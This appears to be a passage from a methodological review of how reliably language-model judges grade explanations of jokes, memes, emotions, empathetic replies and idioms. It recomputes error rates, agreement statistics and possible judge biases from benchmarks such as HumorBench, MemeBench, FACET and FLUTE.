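Checking for required elements also favours models that list several possible readings. Some models ignored the 200-word limit, and Narad and colleagues cut their answers only to the last 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Two of these models, R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, included their reasoning in the answer, so their answers may contain several interpretations that they later dropped. Both beat the models they were built from, which Narad and colleagues take as evidence that training on mathematics and code helps models understand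 humour. But some of the improvement might come from longer answers, which have more room to mention the right element.

### Removing elements on which the judge contradicted itself

Narad and colleagues started with 655 elements, some of them vague. To find the vague ones, they had GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain each joke, then ran the judge on the same explanation ten times. If the verdicts differed by more than 30%, they rewrote the element or removed it. They repeated this until fewer than 5% of elements failed the test, which left 499. If the 30% refers to the share of verdicts in the minority, an element could stay even if three of its ten verdicts differed from the other seven.

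Filtering by consistency is an easy way to find badly worded elements, but it cannot find elements that the judge consistently gets wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental coaching chatbot, warns that a consistent judge may still disagree with people. It cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

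The filter also changes what the benchmark contains. An element can get mixed verdicts because it is vague, or because the joke is subtle and explanations of it are hard to classify. The filter removes both kinds, leaving elements that suit GPT-4o as a judge. Filtering with a different judge might have left a different set, and GPT-4o would probably do worse on new, unfiltered elements.

Separately, a former chief cartoon editor of the New Yorker reviewed 30 randomly chosen elements and found them all fair. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 30, up to about 10% of all the elements could still be faulty. The reviewer may also have been Bob Mankoff, a co-author of the paper who used to be the magazine's cartoon editor.

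Narad and colleagues also report results for the 100 elements that models missed most often, some of which seem hard to satisfy. In one cartoon, an upset elf at a laptop says of a message from Santa that "it goes way, way beyond jolly". The element requires the explanation to present Santa as a boss making an inappropriate advance on an employee, and no model passed. An explanation that mentioned a lewd email from Santa but not the workplace relationship would show a good grasp of the joke, yet a strict judge could fail it. Choosing the most-missed elements therefore selects for elements that are too specific or too strictly judged, as well as for hard jokes.

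### How often the judge was wrong

To test GPT-4o as the judge, Narad and colleagues collected 300 expert judgments of explanations by three models. GPT-4o's judgments matched 92% of them. They report that GPT-4o accepted an average of 14.79% of each model's inadequate explanations (the false positive rate) and rejected an average of 6.51% of the adequate ones (the false negative rate). These averages weight the three models equally, although the models produced different numbers of adequate and inadequate explanations.

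The paper gives only percentages, but the counts can be worked out if each model contributed 100 judgments. The counts below match the published rates exactly for Gemini and GPT-4o and very closely for Claude.

| Evaluated model | Good explanations | Wrongly rejected | Bad explanations | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 4 | 27 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
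| All three | 243 | 16 | 57 | 8 |

Across the pooled counts, the judge accepted 93.4% of the explanations in which the expert found the required element (sensitivity) and rejected 86.0% of those in which the expert did not (specificity).

The 92% agreement is less impressive given that a judge that accepted every explanation would score 81%. The model judge accepted 235 explanations and the expert 243, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.676. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.676) / (1 − 0.676), or about 0.75. That is a good result for a model judge, but Narad and colleagues do not report how often two experts would agree on these elements, so it cannot be compared with agreement between humans.

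Judges of other material can be far worse at rejecting bad answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on feedback about students' faulty computer programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The tasks are very different, but HumorBench's judge probably has better specificity partly because it is told which idea to look for in an explanation and doesn't need to work out the joke. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they gave GPT-4 a reference solution to mathematics questions.

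### Are the scores an upper bound?

In the sample above, the judge wrongly accepted 8 explanations and wrongly rejected 16. It passed 78.3% of the explanations, while the expert passed 81.0%, so the judge's score was too low. Narad and colleagues conclude instead that the judge is lenient and that HumorBench scores are upper bounds on the models' real performance, because the false positive rate is higher than the false negative rate. But the false negative rate applies to a larger group, the explanations the expert accepted, so a lower rate can still produce more errors.

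Whether a score is too high or too low depends on how good the evaluated model is. If a model truly covers a share p of the elements, the judge will pass it on

0.934p + 0.140(1 − p)

of them. This equals p when p is about 0.68. Models that truly cover more than about 68% of the elements will score too low, and weaker models will score too high. The table applies this calculation, which is not in the paper, to several true pass rates.

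| True pass rate | Expected score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 85.5% |
| 68% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 37.8% |

A perfect model should therefore score only about 93%. OpenAI's o3 came first with 87.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 92.5%, so the benchmark may be nearer to its ceiling than it appears. The leaderboard from Narad and colleagues is still dated July 2025, and newer models would presumably score in the range where the judge's scores are too low. On the 100 hardest elements, where o3 scored 59.85% and most models scored below 50%, the same error rates would make the scores too high. But the judge may make more mistakes on hard elements, so the calculation is less reliable there.

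The 68% is a rough estimate because it depends on only 57 bad explanations. A 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 7% to 25%. If the false negative rate stayed the same, the judge's errors could cancel anywhere between 53% and 79%. The figures for individual models are even less certain. Claude's false positive rate of nearly 20% comes from about two mistakes in ten bad explanations.

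This also limits what the study can show about self-preference. Narad and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the judge, gave no significant advantage to its own explanations. It wrongly accepted 4 of its own 27 bad explanations and 4 of the other models' 30. With so few errors, the comparison could easily miss a moderate bias.

### Four checklists for each meme

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses longer checklists and a stricter rule for passing. It contains 1,253 memes, 768 in Chinese and 485 in English, and about half of them concern anime, comics or games. Unlike HumorBench, it shows the evaluated model the image itself.

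An explanation of a meme counts as a success only if it meets every requirement on four checklists. The visual checklist covers what the image shows, including any text. The identity checklist requires the exact names of characters and other references. The knowledge checklist covers the background facts, and the reasoning checklist covers how these combine to make the joke. A meme has 12.2 requirements on average.

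One Chinese meme shows Zhuge Liang, a strategist in the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, holding an Oscar after the funeral of his rival Zhou Yu. The joke is that his weeping at the funeral was a performance good enough to win an acting award. One model correctly described an ancient Chinese official with an Oscar, but it did not recognise Zhuge Liang and interpreted the meme as a comment on political scheming. The description earns credit on the visual checklist, while the other three checklists show where the explanation failed.

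A bilingual annotator wrote a reference explanation for every meme, and Gemini-3.1-Pro converted these into structured annotations with checklists. Wang and colleagues checked the results automatically and reviewed selected items by hand, but some odd annotations remain. One meme contrasts the 4 KB of memory NASA used to reach the Moon with a modern computer that can barely run a Chrome tab. The annotation lists "4 KB of RAM in 1969" as the identity of a giant winged figure, although it is only a label on the picture. A judge that required exact names could therefore fail a good explanation.

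### Requiring two judges to agree

Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 judge each explanation separately, and a requirement counts as met only if both accept it. The paper's main text applies this rule to each requirement, while the appendix applies it to each of the four checklists. Both versions give the same result because a checklist passes only if every requirement on it is met.

Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human labels for 150 explanations. Two people labelled every requirement and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table gives Cohen's kappa. The first row compares the two people before that discussion, and the other rows compare the judges with the final labels.

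| Raters compared | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro and final labels | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 and final labels | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Both judges combined and final labels | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Agreement is highest for identity, where a judge mostly has to look for a name. It is lower for reasoning and lowest for the visual checklist. People also agreed least on the visual checklist, perhaps because an image contains many details and explanations vary in how fully they describe them.

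The combined judges come close to human–human agreement, but the comparison slightly favours them because labels agreed through discussion should contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels. One of the two people had written the original references and the other had helped revise them, so outside readers might agree less with the judges. The differences are also small. With 150 explanations, a change of 0.03 in kappa is about two verdicts, and if roughly half the explanations succeeded, each kappa for overall success has a margin of error of about 0.09.

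Using two judges also provides limited protection, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and the panel of nine was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

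Suppose two judges each accept 20% of bad explanations. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. With the correlation Kohli found, both would accept about 10%. MemeBench's judges may share more errors than this because they use the same checklists, so any mistake in a checklist affects both.

Requiring agreement also makes a good explanation more likely to fail, since either judge can reject it. Jain and colleagues measured both effects when they let any 4 of their 14 judges reject a piece of feedback. The panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. MemeBench's paper reports kappa but not sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot tell whether the combined judges are too strict or too lenient, or calculate a break-even point like the one for HumorBench.

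Gemini is the stricter judge, so it mostly determines the combined verdict. When Gemini judged alone, the 26 evaluated models' success rates were only 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points higher than under the two-judge rule, which also requires GPT-5.1's approval.

### What a failed checklist means

Two bilingual people familiar with online memes explained 150 of the memes without seeing the references, and 83.0% of their explanations succeeded. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, succeeded on 60.3% of the full set. The gap was much wider for identity (94.0% for people against 74.6% for the model) and knowledge (90.0% against 69.7%) than for visual content (97.0% against 92.3%). Wang and colleagues do not say whether people or the two judges scored the human explanations. If people did, some of the gap could come from a difference in strictness between them and the judges.

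An explanation can fail even when its writer understood the meme. Another person compared the two human explanations of each meme with its reference and found them fully compatible for 82.7% of the memes. For another 15.3%, they gave the same core reading but differed in less important details, and the remaining 2.0% involved a real conflict. Since 17% of the human explanations failed, many of those failures probably came from leaving out a required detail, not from missing the joke.

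Requiring every item to pass also magnifies the judges' errors. If a judge correctly recognised 99% of the requirements that an explanation met, and its errors were independent, an explanation that met all 12 requirements would pass only 89% of the time. If the judge recognised 98%, the explanation would pass 78% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the losses are probably smaller, but a long checklist can still produce low scores even when the judge is lenient on individual items. Accepting three checklists out of four raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate to 73.5% and left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

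Separate checklists should at least show what kind of content a model is missing. The paper's main finding is that models describe images better than they supply the necessary background. Under the two-judge rule, Gemini-3.1-Pro passed the visual checklist 22.6 points more often than the knowledge checklist. Every model shows this gap under both judges, but its size depends heavily on the judge. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the gap is 23.2 points when Gemini is the only judge and only 9.9 when GPT-5.1 is, not far from the 7 points for people. The model's main weakness also changes under GPT-5.1, which fails it more often on identity than on knowledge.

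Both judges agree with the human labels about equally well on knowledge, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.75, so the labels don't show which judge is right, and human raters would probably put the size of the gap somewhere between the two judges' estimates. A checklist makes clear what a judge is checking, but judges can still differ over how fully an explanation has to state a fact.

### Gemini as annotator, judge and winner

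Gemini-3.1-Pro structured the references, served as one of the judges and finished first. Gemini-3-Flash, from the same family, came second with 53.7%, compared with 40.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Wang and colleagues publish each judge's results separately, which provides a partial check for favouritism. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each judge rated successful.

| Evaluated model | Gemini-3.1-Pro as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Difference |
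|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 62.8 | 72.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 63.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42.5 | 55.1 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.8 | 40.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.3 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 19.0 | 28.1 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 41.2 | 52.6 | 11.4 |

GPT-5.1 gave every model a higher score than the Gemini judge did, and both judges ranked the two Gemini models first, so their lead does not depend on Gemini's own scoring. If each judge scored its own family more leniently, the gap between the two judges' scores should be larger for GPT models than for Gemini models. The gap averages 11.2 points for the three GPT models and 7.5 for the two Gemini models, which fits a mild family preference. But it is larger for Kimi, which is related to neither judge, than for two of the GPT models, so ordinary variation between models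 could also explain the pattern. Any family preference would be far too small to explain Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol, which is 20.3 points with Gemini as judge and 17.6 with GPT-5.1.

The table cannot rule out a bias that both judges share, such as one toward Gemini's writing style. Measuring the judges' errors against human labels for each model family would test this, but the paper reports agreement only for all 150 explanations together, and splitting them by family would leave few in each. It also does not report agreement separately for Chinese and English memes, although Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded on only 49.9% of the Chinese memes, compared with 76.7% of the English ones.

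The table also cannot show whether Gemini gained from structuring the references. A person wrote the underlying explanations, but Gemini turned them into requirements and may have emphasised details that it would also tend to mention in its own answers. Both judges used those requirements, so switching judges would not remove any such advantage. A better test would be to have people or an unrelated model write new requirements from the same explanations, then see whether Gemini's lead shrinks.

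## Grading explanations of emotion

A checklist works for grading explanations of a joke because somebody can usually write down the joke's point. It is harder to write one for emotions, since two careful people can watch the same video and reach different but defensible conclusions about how someone feels. Research on emotion also mixes three tasks, and a judge that grades one well may grade another badly.

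### Naming, explaining and replying

An example from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, can illustrate the difference between naming an emotion, explaining it and replying with empathy. A woman takes the day off to prepare an anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home at 10 p.m. without a gift, although a week earlier he reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Naming her emotion takes a word, such as "hurt". Explaining it means giving the cause and the cues. The birthday reminder shows that her husband can remember such dates, so forgetting this one looks like indifference. Replying with empathy is a different skill because the reply has to help her. A warm reply may do that without explaining anything, and even a correct explanation may seem cold when she is upset.

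Checking whether a model has named the right emotion often requires no judge. Lv and colleagues had models choose from 62 emotions and counted only exact matches with the experts' answer. This strict method gave no credit for close answers, such as when most models chose "grievance" for an office scene that the experts had labelled "aversion/dissatisfaction". *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) is more forgiving and uses a judge to decide whether a proposed emotion is plausible. The judges' decisions matched human labels 69–91% of the time, but easy rejections of emotions that no annotator had chosen can inflate this percentage.

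An explanation can clearly convey the wrong emotion, so high agreement on which emotion it conveys doesn't show that it is correct. In *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025), people and GPT-4.1-mini agreed 92.9% of the time on which emotion an explanation conveyed, which shows that the explanations were clear. People rated how well the explanations fitted the videos in a separate task.

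### Matching clues and labels to a reference

*Explainable Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern for grading emotion explanations that some researchers still follow. For each of 100 video clips of people showing some emotion, three annotators noted clues in the face and body, the tone of voice, the words and the surroundings. ChatGPT merged these notes into a reference explanation and summarised the emotion, and the team checked the result by hand.

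ChatGPT then compared each model's explanation with the reference and gave two scores from 1 to 10, one for the overlap in clues and one for the overlap in emotion labels. It had no access to the video, so it could not credit a real clue that the annotators had missed.

In one clip, a man says "I was very happy, now are you satisfied?" The reference labels his emotion as anger, based on his agitated tone, trembling voice, stutter and furrowed brows. All six evaluated models labeled him happy. A judge without the reference might easily have accepted that answer, because the words alone support it.

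Another clip shows why the label and the clues need separate scores. A man says he has no grandfather and does not want his gift. The model Video-ChatGPT correctly described him as annoyed, but it based this partly on a phone call that never took place.

The two scores overlapped in practice. For the clue score, Lian and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to summarise the emotional state in each text before comparing them, which is close to what the label score measures. Across the six models, the average clue and label scores correlate at 0.91. The clue scores also varied less, from 6.41 for the weakest model to 7.21 for the strongest, while the label scores ran from 4.00 to 5.78. Lian and colleagues planned to have six annotators rate 120 explanations as a human check, but the results table is blank in the first version of the paper, so the method was introduced without published evidence that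 ChatGPT agreed with people.

The use of GPT models to grade explanations of emotion has spread. *Emotion-LLaMA* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo and told it to consider contradictions and irrelevant details as well as overlap. *DEEMO* (2025) used GPT-4o mini for the same task. *Nano-EmoX* (2026) went back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, to follow the benchmark's official method. Keeping an old judge makes new scores comparable with earlier ones, but it also preserves that judge's mistakes.

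Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, point out two weaknesses of comparing an explanation with a single reference. The reference cannot list every defensible reading, so a good explanation may lose marks for including something else. An explanation can also closely resemble the reference and still be wrong. To train better judges, they made small edits to good explanations. In one example, a speaker says "Look at yourself now" in a tense voice and with a serious expression, and the original explanation describes this as "criticism or concern". The edit changes that to "empathy or reassurance" and leaves the rest of the 87-word explanation unchanged. Nearly all the clues still match, so a judge that mainly counted matching clues would give it a high score. Their other edits exaggerate or understate the emotion, contradict something visible or audible, or remove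 the evidence from one source, such as the voice.

Some newer benchmarks have the judge grade the parts of an explanation separately. In *MME-Emotion* (2025), the judge marks each step of an emotion explanation as right or wrong, and the score is the share of correct steps. Five experts checked 373 steps, and the intraclass correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.97. This is far higher than most results for judges of jokes, perhaps because a single step is often a simple observation. But an explanation can score well and still name the wrong emotion. In the clip of the angry man, two models correctly described a man in a suit in front of wooden windows, which has nothing to do with his anger. If an explanation made four such observations and then called him happy, it could score 80%.

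*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) limits this problem by scoring emotion explanations separately for evidence from the face, body, scene and audio. Its judge, Qwen3.5-plus, agreed closely with experts on 173 samples.

### Choosing between two explanations

Another solution is to drop the reference and ask which of two explanations is better. *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could make this choice as people do. The judge received a video and two descriptions of the person's emotion and the cues for it.

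Three master's students from the team's lab compared the descriptions for 1,368 clips, and the team kept only the 574 clips on which all three agreed. The table shows how well some of the judges matched the students, measured by weighted F1, which is close to accuracy here. The scores leave out ties, and guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows how often a judge gave the same answer after the two descriptions swapped places.

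| Judge | Match with people (%) | Same answer after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 64.6 |

GPT-4o changed its answer for more than a third of the pairs when only the order within each pair changed. But consistency alone is weak evidence of good grading. With one prompt, an older model called Otter was 100% consistent, apparently because it called every pair a tie.

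Before the filtering, pairs of students agreed 69.3% of the time, not counting ties. Lian and colleagues treat this as the upper bound for a judge. Qwen2.5-Omni's score is only two points lower, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different clips. The students' figure must include clips on which they disagreed, since their agreement on the remaining clips is 100% by definition, while the judges were tested only on those remaining, clearer clips.

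A fairer benchmark for Qwen2.5-Omni's 67% is how often a fourth similar student would agree with three who were unanimous. The students' pairwise agreement of 69.3% implies a rate of at least 80%. This is a rough calculation that is not in the paper, and it assumes that the students chose independently and ignores ties. The model's score is therefore well below what a person would probably achieve.

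Qwen2.5-Omni scored 63.4% when asked to choose directly between two explanations. It did best when it first described the video and then compared both explanations with that description. This second method is risky, though, because a model that mistakes a sarcastic tone for happiness will compare the explanations with an incorrect description.

The same judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, did much better on a newer test. For the competition described in *MER 2026*, Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of emotion descriptions and kept 379 on which the annotators agreed. Qwen2.5-Omni matched the human choice with a weighted F1 of 78.7%, though the new pairs may have been easier to tell apart. Lian and colleagues conclude that a judge needs all the video's channels, but Qwen2.5-VL, which cannot process sound, reached 76.8%. In plain accuracy, the two models differed by only four clips.

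Preference comparisons can rank the evaluated models, but they cannot show whether the best model's explanations are any good. For example, if both explanations call an angry man happy, the grader still picks one as better.

### Experts and judges on empathetic replies

FACET, a benchmark by Lv and colleagues, has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. Two of its three tasks, naming emotions and reasoning about social situations, have a fixed answer key. For the third, replying with empathy, a judge compares two models' replies to someone in distress, using criteria written by psychologists.

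Lv and colleagues tested seven models on 75 questions to choose the judge. Three psychological experts labelled a total of 405 instances. The experts and judges considered five qualities. Emotion matching is whether the reply's tone suits the person's feelings, and empathetic understanding is whether the reply shows an understanding of what hurts in this particular case. Emotion regulation is whether it offers useful ways of coping, and emotion deepening is whether it asks questions that help the person explore the feeling. Expression naturalness is whether it sounds like ordinary conversation. The table gives kappa for agreement with the experts.

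| Quality | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Range for all seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion matching | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.771–0.843 |
| Empathetic understanding | 0.741 | 0.786 | 0.728–0.803 |
| Emotion regulation | 0.723 | 0.757 | 0.721–0.824 |
| Emotion deepening | 0.664 | 0.823 | 0.623–0.823 |
| Expression naturalness | 0.570 | 0.429 | 0.331–0.570 |
| Total | 0.641 | 0.665 | 0.565–0.665 |

Agreement was strong on emotion matching for every judge and fairly strong on understanding and regulation. It was weakest on naturalness, where six of the seven judges scored below 0.43. Lv and colleagues suggest that judges tend to favour structured but mechanical replies. A judge may accept a stock phrase such as "I understand your feelings" as empathy when an expert may take it as a sign that nobody is listening.

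They chose Gemini 2.5 Pro because it did best on naturalness and its agreement with the experts varied least across the five qualities. They call this small variation stability, which does not show that Gemini gave the same verdict when asked twice. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more than Gemini did on the other four qualities and overall. Gemini's advantage on naturalness is also uncertain, because if the 405 instances were spread evenly, each quality had only 81, and Gemini's score of 0.570 has a margin of error of nearly 0.2. The calibration results also give no figure for agreement between the experts to compare with that score.

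One of FACET's main findings depends on the choice of judge. In Chinese, GPT-5 ranked second of nine models on the questions with fixed answers but last on the replies, while Kimi K2 ranked seventh on the questions and second on the replies. This suggests that a test of naming emotions is a poor substitute for a test of replying. However, the size of the contrast partly reflects the judge's instructions to penalise features such as long replies and lists of advice, which GPT-5 often produced. The judge, Gemini, was also one of the nine models, and hiding the models' names, as Lv and colleagues did, does not stop a judge from favouring a style like its own.

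None of these kappas measures how well Gemini would grade an explanation of an emotion. A judge could recognise that a reply's tone suits the hurt wife but be unable to tell whether an explanation has identified why she is hurt.

### English and Ukrainian replies

Chorna (2026), in *SPLIT*, also studied empathetic replies and found much weaker agreement. Three models each replied in English and Ukrainian to 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension, producing 3,000 replies. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and Chorna averaged their scores. One native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English rated 300 of the replies.

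| Criterion | Correlation with the rater | Average size of error | Judges' mean minus rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic accuracy | 0.198 | 0.721 | +0.281 |
| Linguistic naturalness | 0.149 | 0.810 | +0.506 |
| Contextual and cultural grounding | −0.095 | 0.892 | −0.114 |

The correlation for empathetic accuracy is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but weak, and the judges' scores account for only about 4% of the variation in the rater's scores. For cultural grounding, the correlation is slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.10), so there is no evidence of meaningful agreement.

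The judges' average for cultural grounding is close to the rater's only because large errors cancel out. The next table gives the average scores for this criterion, based on 50 replies per model and language for the rater and all 500 for the judges.

| Evaluated model | Rater, English | Rater, Ukrainian | Judges, English | Judges, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
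| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The rater, a native speaker, found that Gemini's and Llama's replies were much worse in Ukrainian than in English, with stiff phrasing and clichés that read like translations. The judges rated both models' Ukrainian replies higher than their English ones. They may have treated the use of Ukrainian as a sign of cultural fit, though Chorna did not test this. A developer who relied on the judges would conclude that the Ukrainian replies needed less work than the English ones.

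Combining the two languages probably makes the correlation look worse than it would in either language alone. The rater's scores mostly fell from English to Ukrainian while the judges' rose, which lowers the combined correlation even if the judges could tell better replies from worse ones within each language. The judges and the rater ranked the three models in the same order in Ukrainian, which is weak evidence that the judges could do so in that language, but in English the rater ranked Gemini first and the judges ranked it last. Separate correlations for each language would help show how well the judges agreed with the rater within each one.

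The rubric may have added to the disagreement. Each point on the scale describes empathy, fluency and cultural awareness together, so a judge has no clear rule for scoring a fluent reply that ignores the person's culture. Like the Igbo study, SPLIT relied on a single human rater, a limitation that Chorna acknowledges. FACET's better results came from comparing pairs of replies under detailed criteria with examples, so they do not show that its judges were better than SPLIT's. In both SPLIT and FACET, however, judges had trouble telling whether a reply sounded natural.

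### One pattern of emotion for two cultures

A judge may also expect people from different cultures to feel the same emotions in the same situation. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. It asked models how strongly they would express various emotions and did not have them grade anyone's explanation or reply.

The human data came from an earlier study of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. Participants rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a scale from 1 to 6. Some of the emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, are socially engaging because they connect people. Others, such as pride and anger, are disengaging because they assert the individual. Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse.

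Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the same questions to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as either a Latin American or a European American. They asked each question 190 times and used Spanish for the Latin American roles. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly in both roles. This was correct for Latin Americans but not for European Americans, even though English-language training data presumably contains far more about European Americans. Neither raising the randomness of the models' answers nor asking them to choose between pairs of emotions corrected the error.

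A simple Western bias doesn't fully explain these errors, because the models misjudged a Western group. They seem to have applied one cultural frame to everybody, and that frame may come as much from their training as friendly assistants as from any real culture. Their answers also varied much less than people's did, so they missed differences within each group as well as between the groups.

If a judge has the same bias, it could prefer the wrong explanation. Suppose a European American wins a prize at work, and one explanation gives the main emotion as pride in beating the competition while another gives it as closeness to the colleagues who helped. A judge biased toward engaging emotions may prefer the second even when the evidence supports the first. A reference explanation might prevent this mistake, but only if its writer understood how people in that culture express emotion. The bias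 may not carry over from answering to judging, however. Testing whether it does would require judges to grade matched explanations like these, with raters from both groups providing the standard.

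## Grading interpretations of figurative and indirect language

An emotion can have several correct explanations, and a figure of speech can have even more. The metaphor "Love is radiance" can mean that love warms and brightens a life, or that people in love visibly glow. If a judge has only one of these readings as its reference, it must decide for itself whether the other is also valid.

Idioms seem safer because dictionaries list their meanings, but a dictionary meaning is only part of what a fluent speaker knows about an idiom.

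### What a reference explanation covers

Literally, someone who "grasps at straws" reaches for stalks too weak to hold a person up, as a drowning swimmer might. The idiom conventionally means trying anything, however unlikely to work, because the situation is desperate. It also connotes an attitude toward the attempt, which speakers usually expect to fail and often pity or scorn. Speakers also know that a lawyer can say it of an opponent's argument, but that it would be cruel to say it to a patient considering one last treatment.

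*FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) has a one-sentence reference explanation for this idiom, which defines it as "to make a desperate attempt to salvage a bad situation". A judge can easily check the conventional meaning against this reference, and would probably catch an explanation that said the person had given up. The reference doesn't mention the straws, so the judge would need its own knowledge to check a description of the literal image. The word "desperate" only hints at the connotation, so an explanation that praised the person for bravely fighting on would agree with the definition but get the speaker's attitude wrong.

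The reference does not help assess proper use. A longer one could describe the image and the attitude, but proper use depends on who is speaking to whom, so it must be tested separately, with its own situations.

### Scoring before model judges

FLUTE contains 9,000 sentence pairs covering idioms, metaphors, similes and sarcasm. Most pairs have one literal and one figurative sentence. The evaluated model labels the literal sentence as supporting or contradicting the other one and generates an explanation. Each pair has one reference explanation, which GPT-3 drafted and experts checked. The experts edited 10% of the explanations for idioms and 40% of those for metaphors.

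Chakrabarty and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 100 by averaging two learned metrics, BERTScore and BLEURT, rather than using a model judge. They counted how often the model chose the right label, and how often it did so with an explanation score above 50 or above 60. For each explanation, three crowdworkers also judged how well it justified the label. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model that they trained on the dataset.

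| Type | Right label | Right label, explanation score above 60 | Human rating of explanations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom | 79.2% | 66.8% | 83.1 |
| Sarcasm | 91.6% | 56.2% | 85.3 |
| Simile | 62.8% | 30.4% | 84.9 |
| Metaphor | 73.3% | 23.7% | 80.2 |

The human ratings barely differ between the four types, but the automatic scores differ widely. When T5 chose the right label, its explanation scored above 60 for 84% of the idioms but only 32% of the metaphors. This is probably because an idiom has a standard definition, which both the references and T5's training examples follow, while a good explanation of a metaphor can take many forms. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdworkers rated only 50 explanations of each type, agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45) and were not asked whether the explanation matched the reference.

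Raters can also score interpretations without a reference if the rubric describes what a good reading does. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, asked GPT-4 and 39 American students to interpret 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry, translated into English. Three undergraduates scored the interpretations without knowing that an AI had written some of them. An interpretation of "Love is radiance", for example, earned 2 points if it used properties of radiance to describe love aptly, 1 if the properties seemed less fitting, and 0 if it was blank or made no comparison. Both of the readings at the start of this section could earn full marks.

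GPT-4 scored higher than every student, although its advantage over the students as a group only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The students and GPT-4 also interpreted reversed metaphors, such as "Radiance is love". In about half of these cases, both interpreted the metaphor in its original order. This is a sensible way to read an odd sentence, but a judge that compared the interpretation closely with the wording might mark it as an error.

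Because the rubric is so open, a score of 2 shows only that a reading is apt. Ichien and colleagues also had a literary critic grade GPT-4's interpretations of eight English poems, including three by the critic. The critic rated seven of the interpretations excellent and one good, but came to suspect that a program had written them because they were accurate yet conveyed little of how a poem feels to a reader. The scale from 0 to 2 does not measure whether an interpretation conveys that feeling.

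### Arabic idioms and proverbs

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on Arabic and English proverbs and Egyptian Arabic idioms. One Egyptian proverb is "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers," which means that one shouldn't try to outsmart the experts. Water-sellers in Egypt once lived together in villages and carried water from the Nile to other neighbourhoods, so a newcomer selling water in their village would find no customers.

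The study tests meaning, use and connotation separately. In the meaning task, a model chooses between two explanations of an idiom, and in the use task it chooses which of two idioms fits a sentence, so neither task needs a judge. On the same 150 Egyptian idioms, the models chose the right explanation 78.5% of the time on average but the right idiom only 64.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on either task. A judge's approval of a model's explanation of an idiom is therefore only weak evidence that the model can use the idiom.

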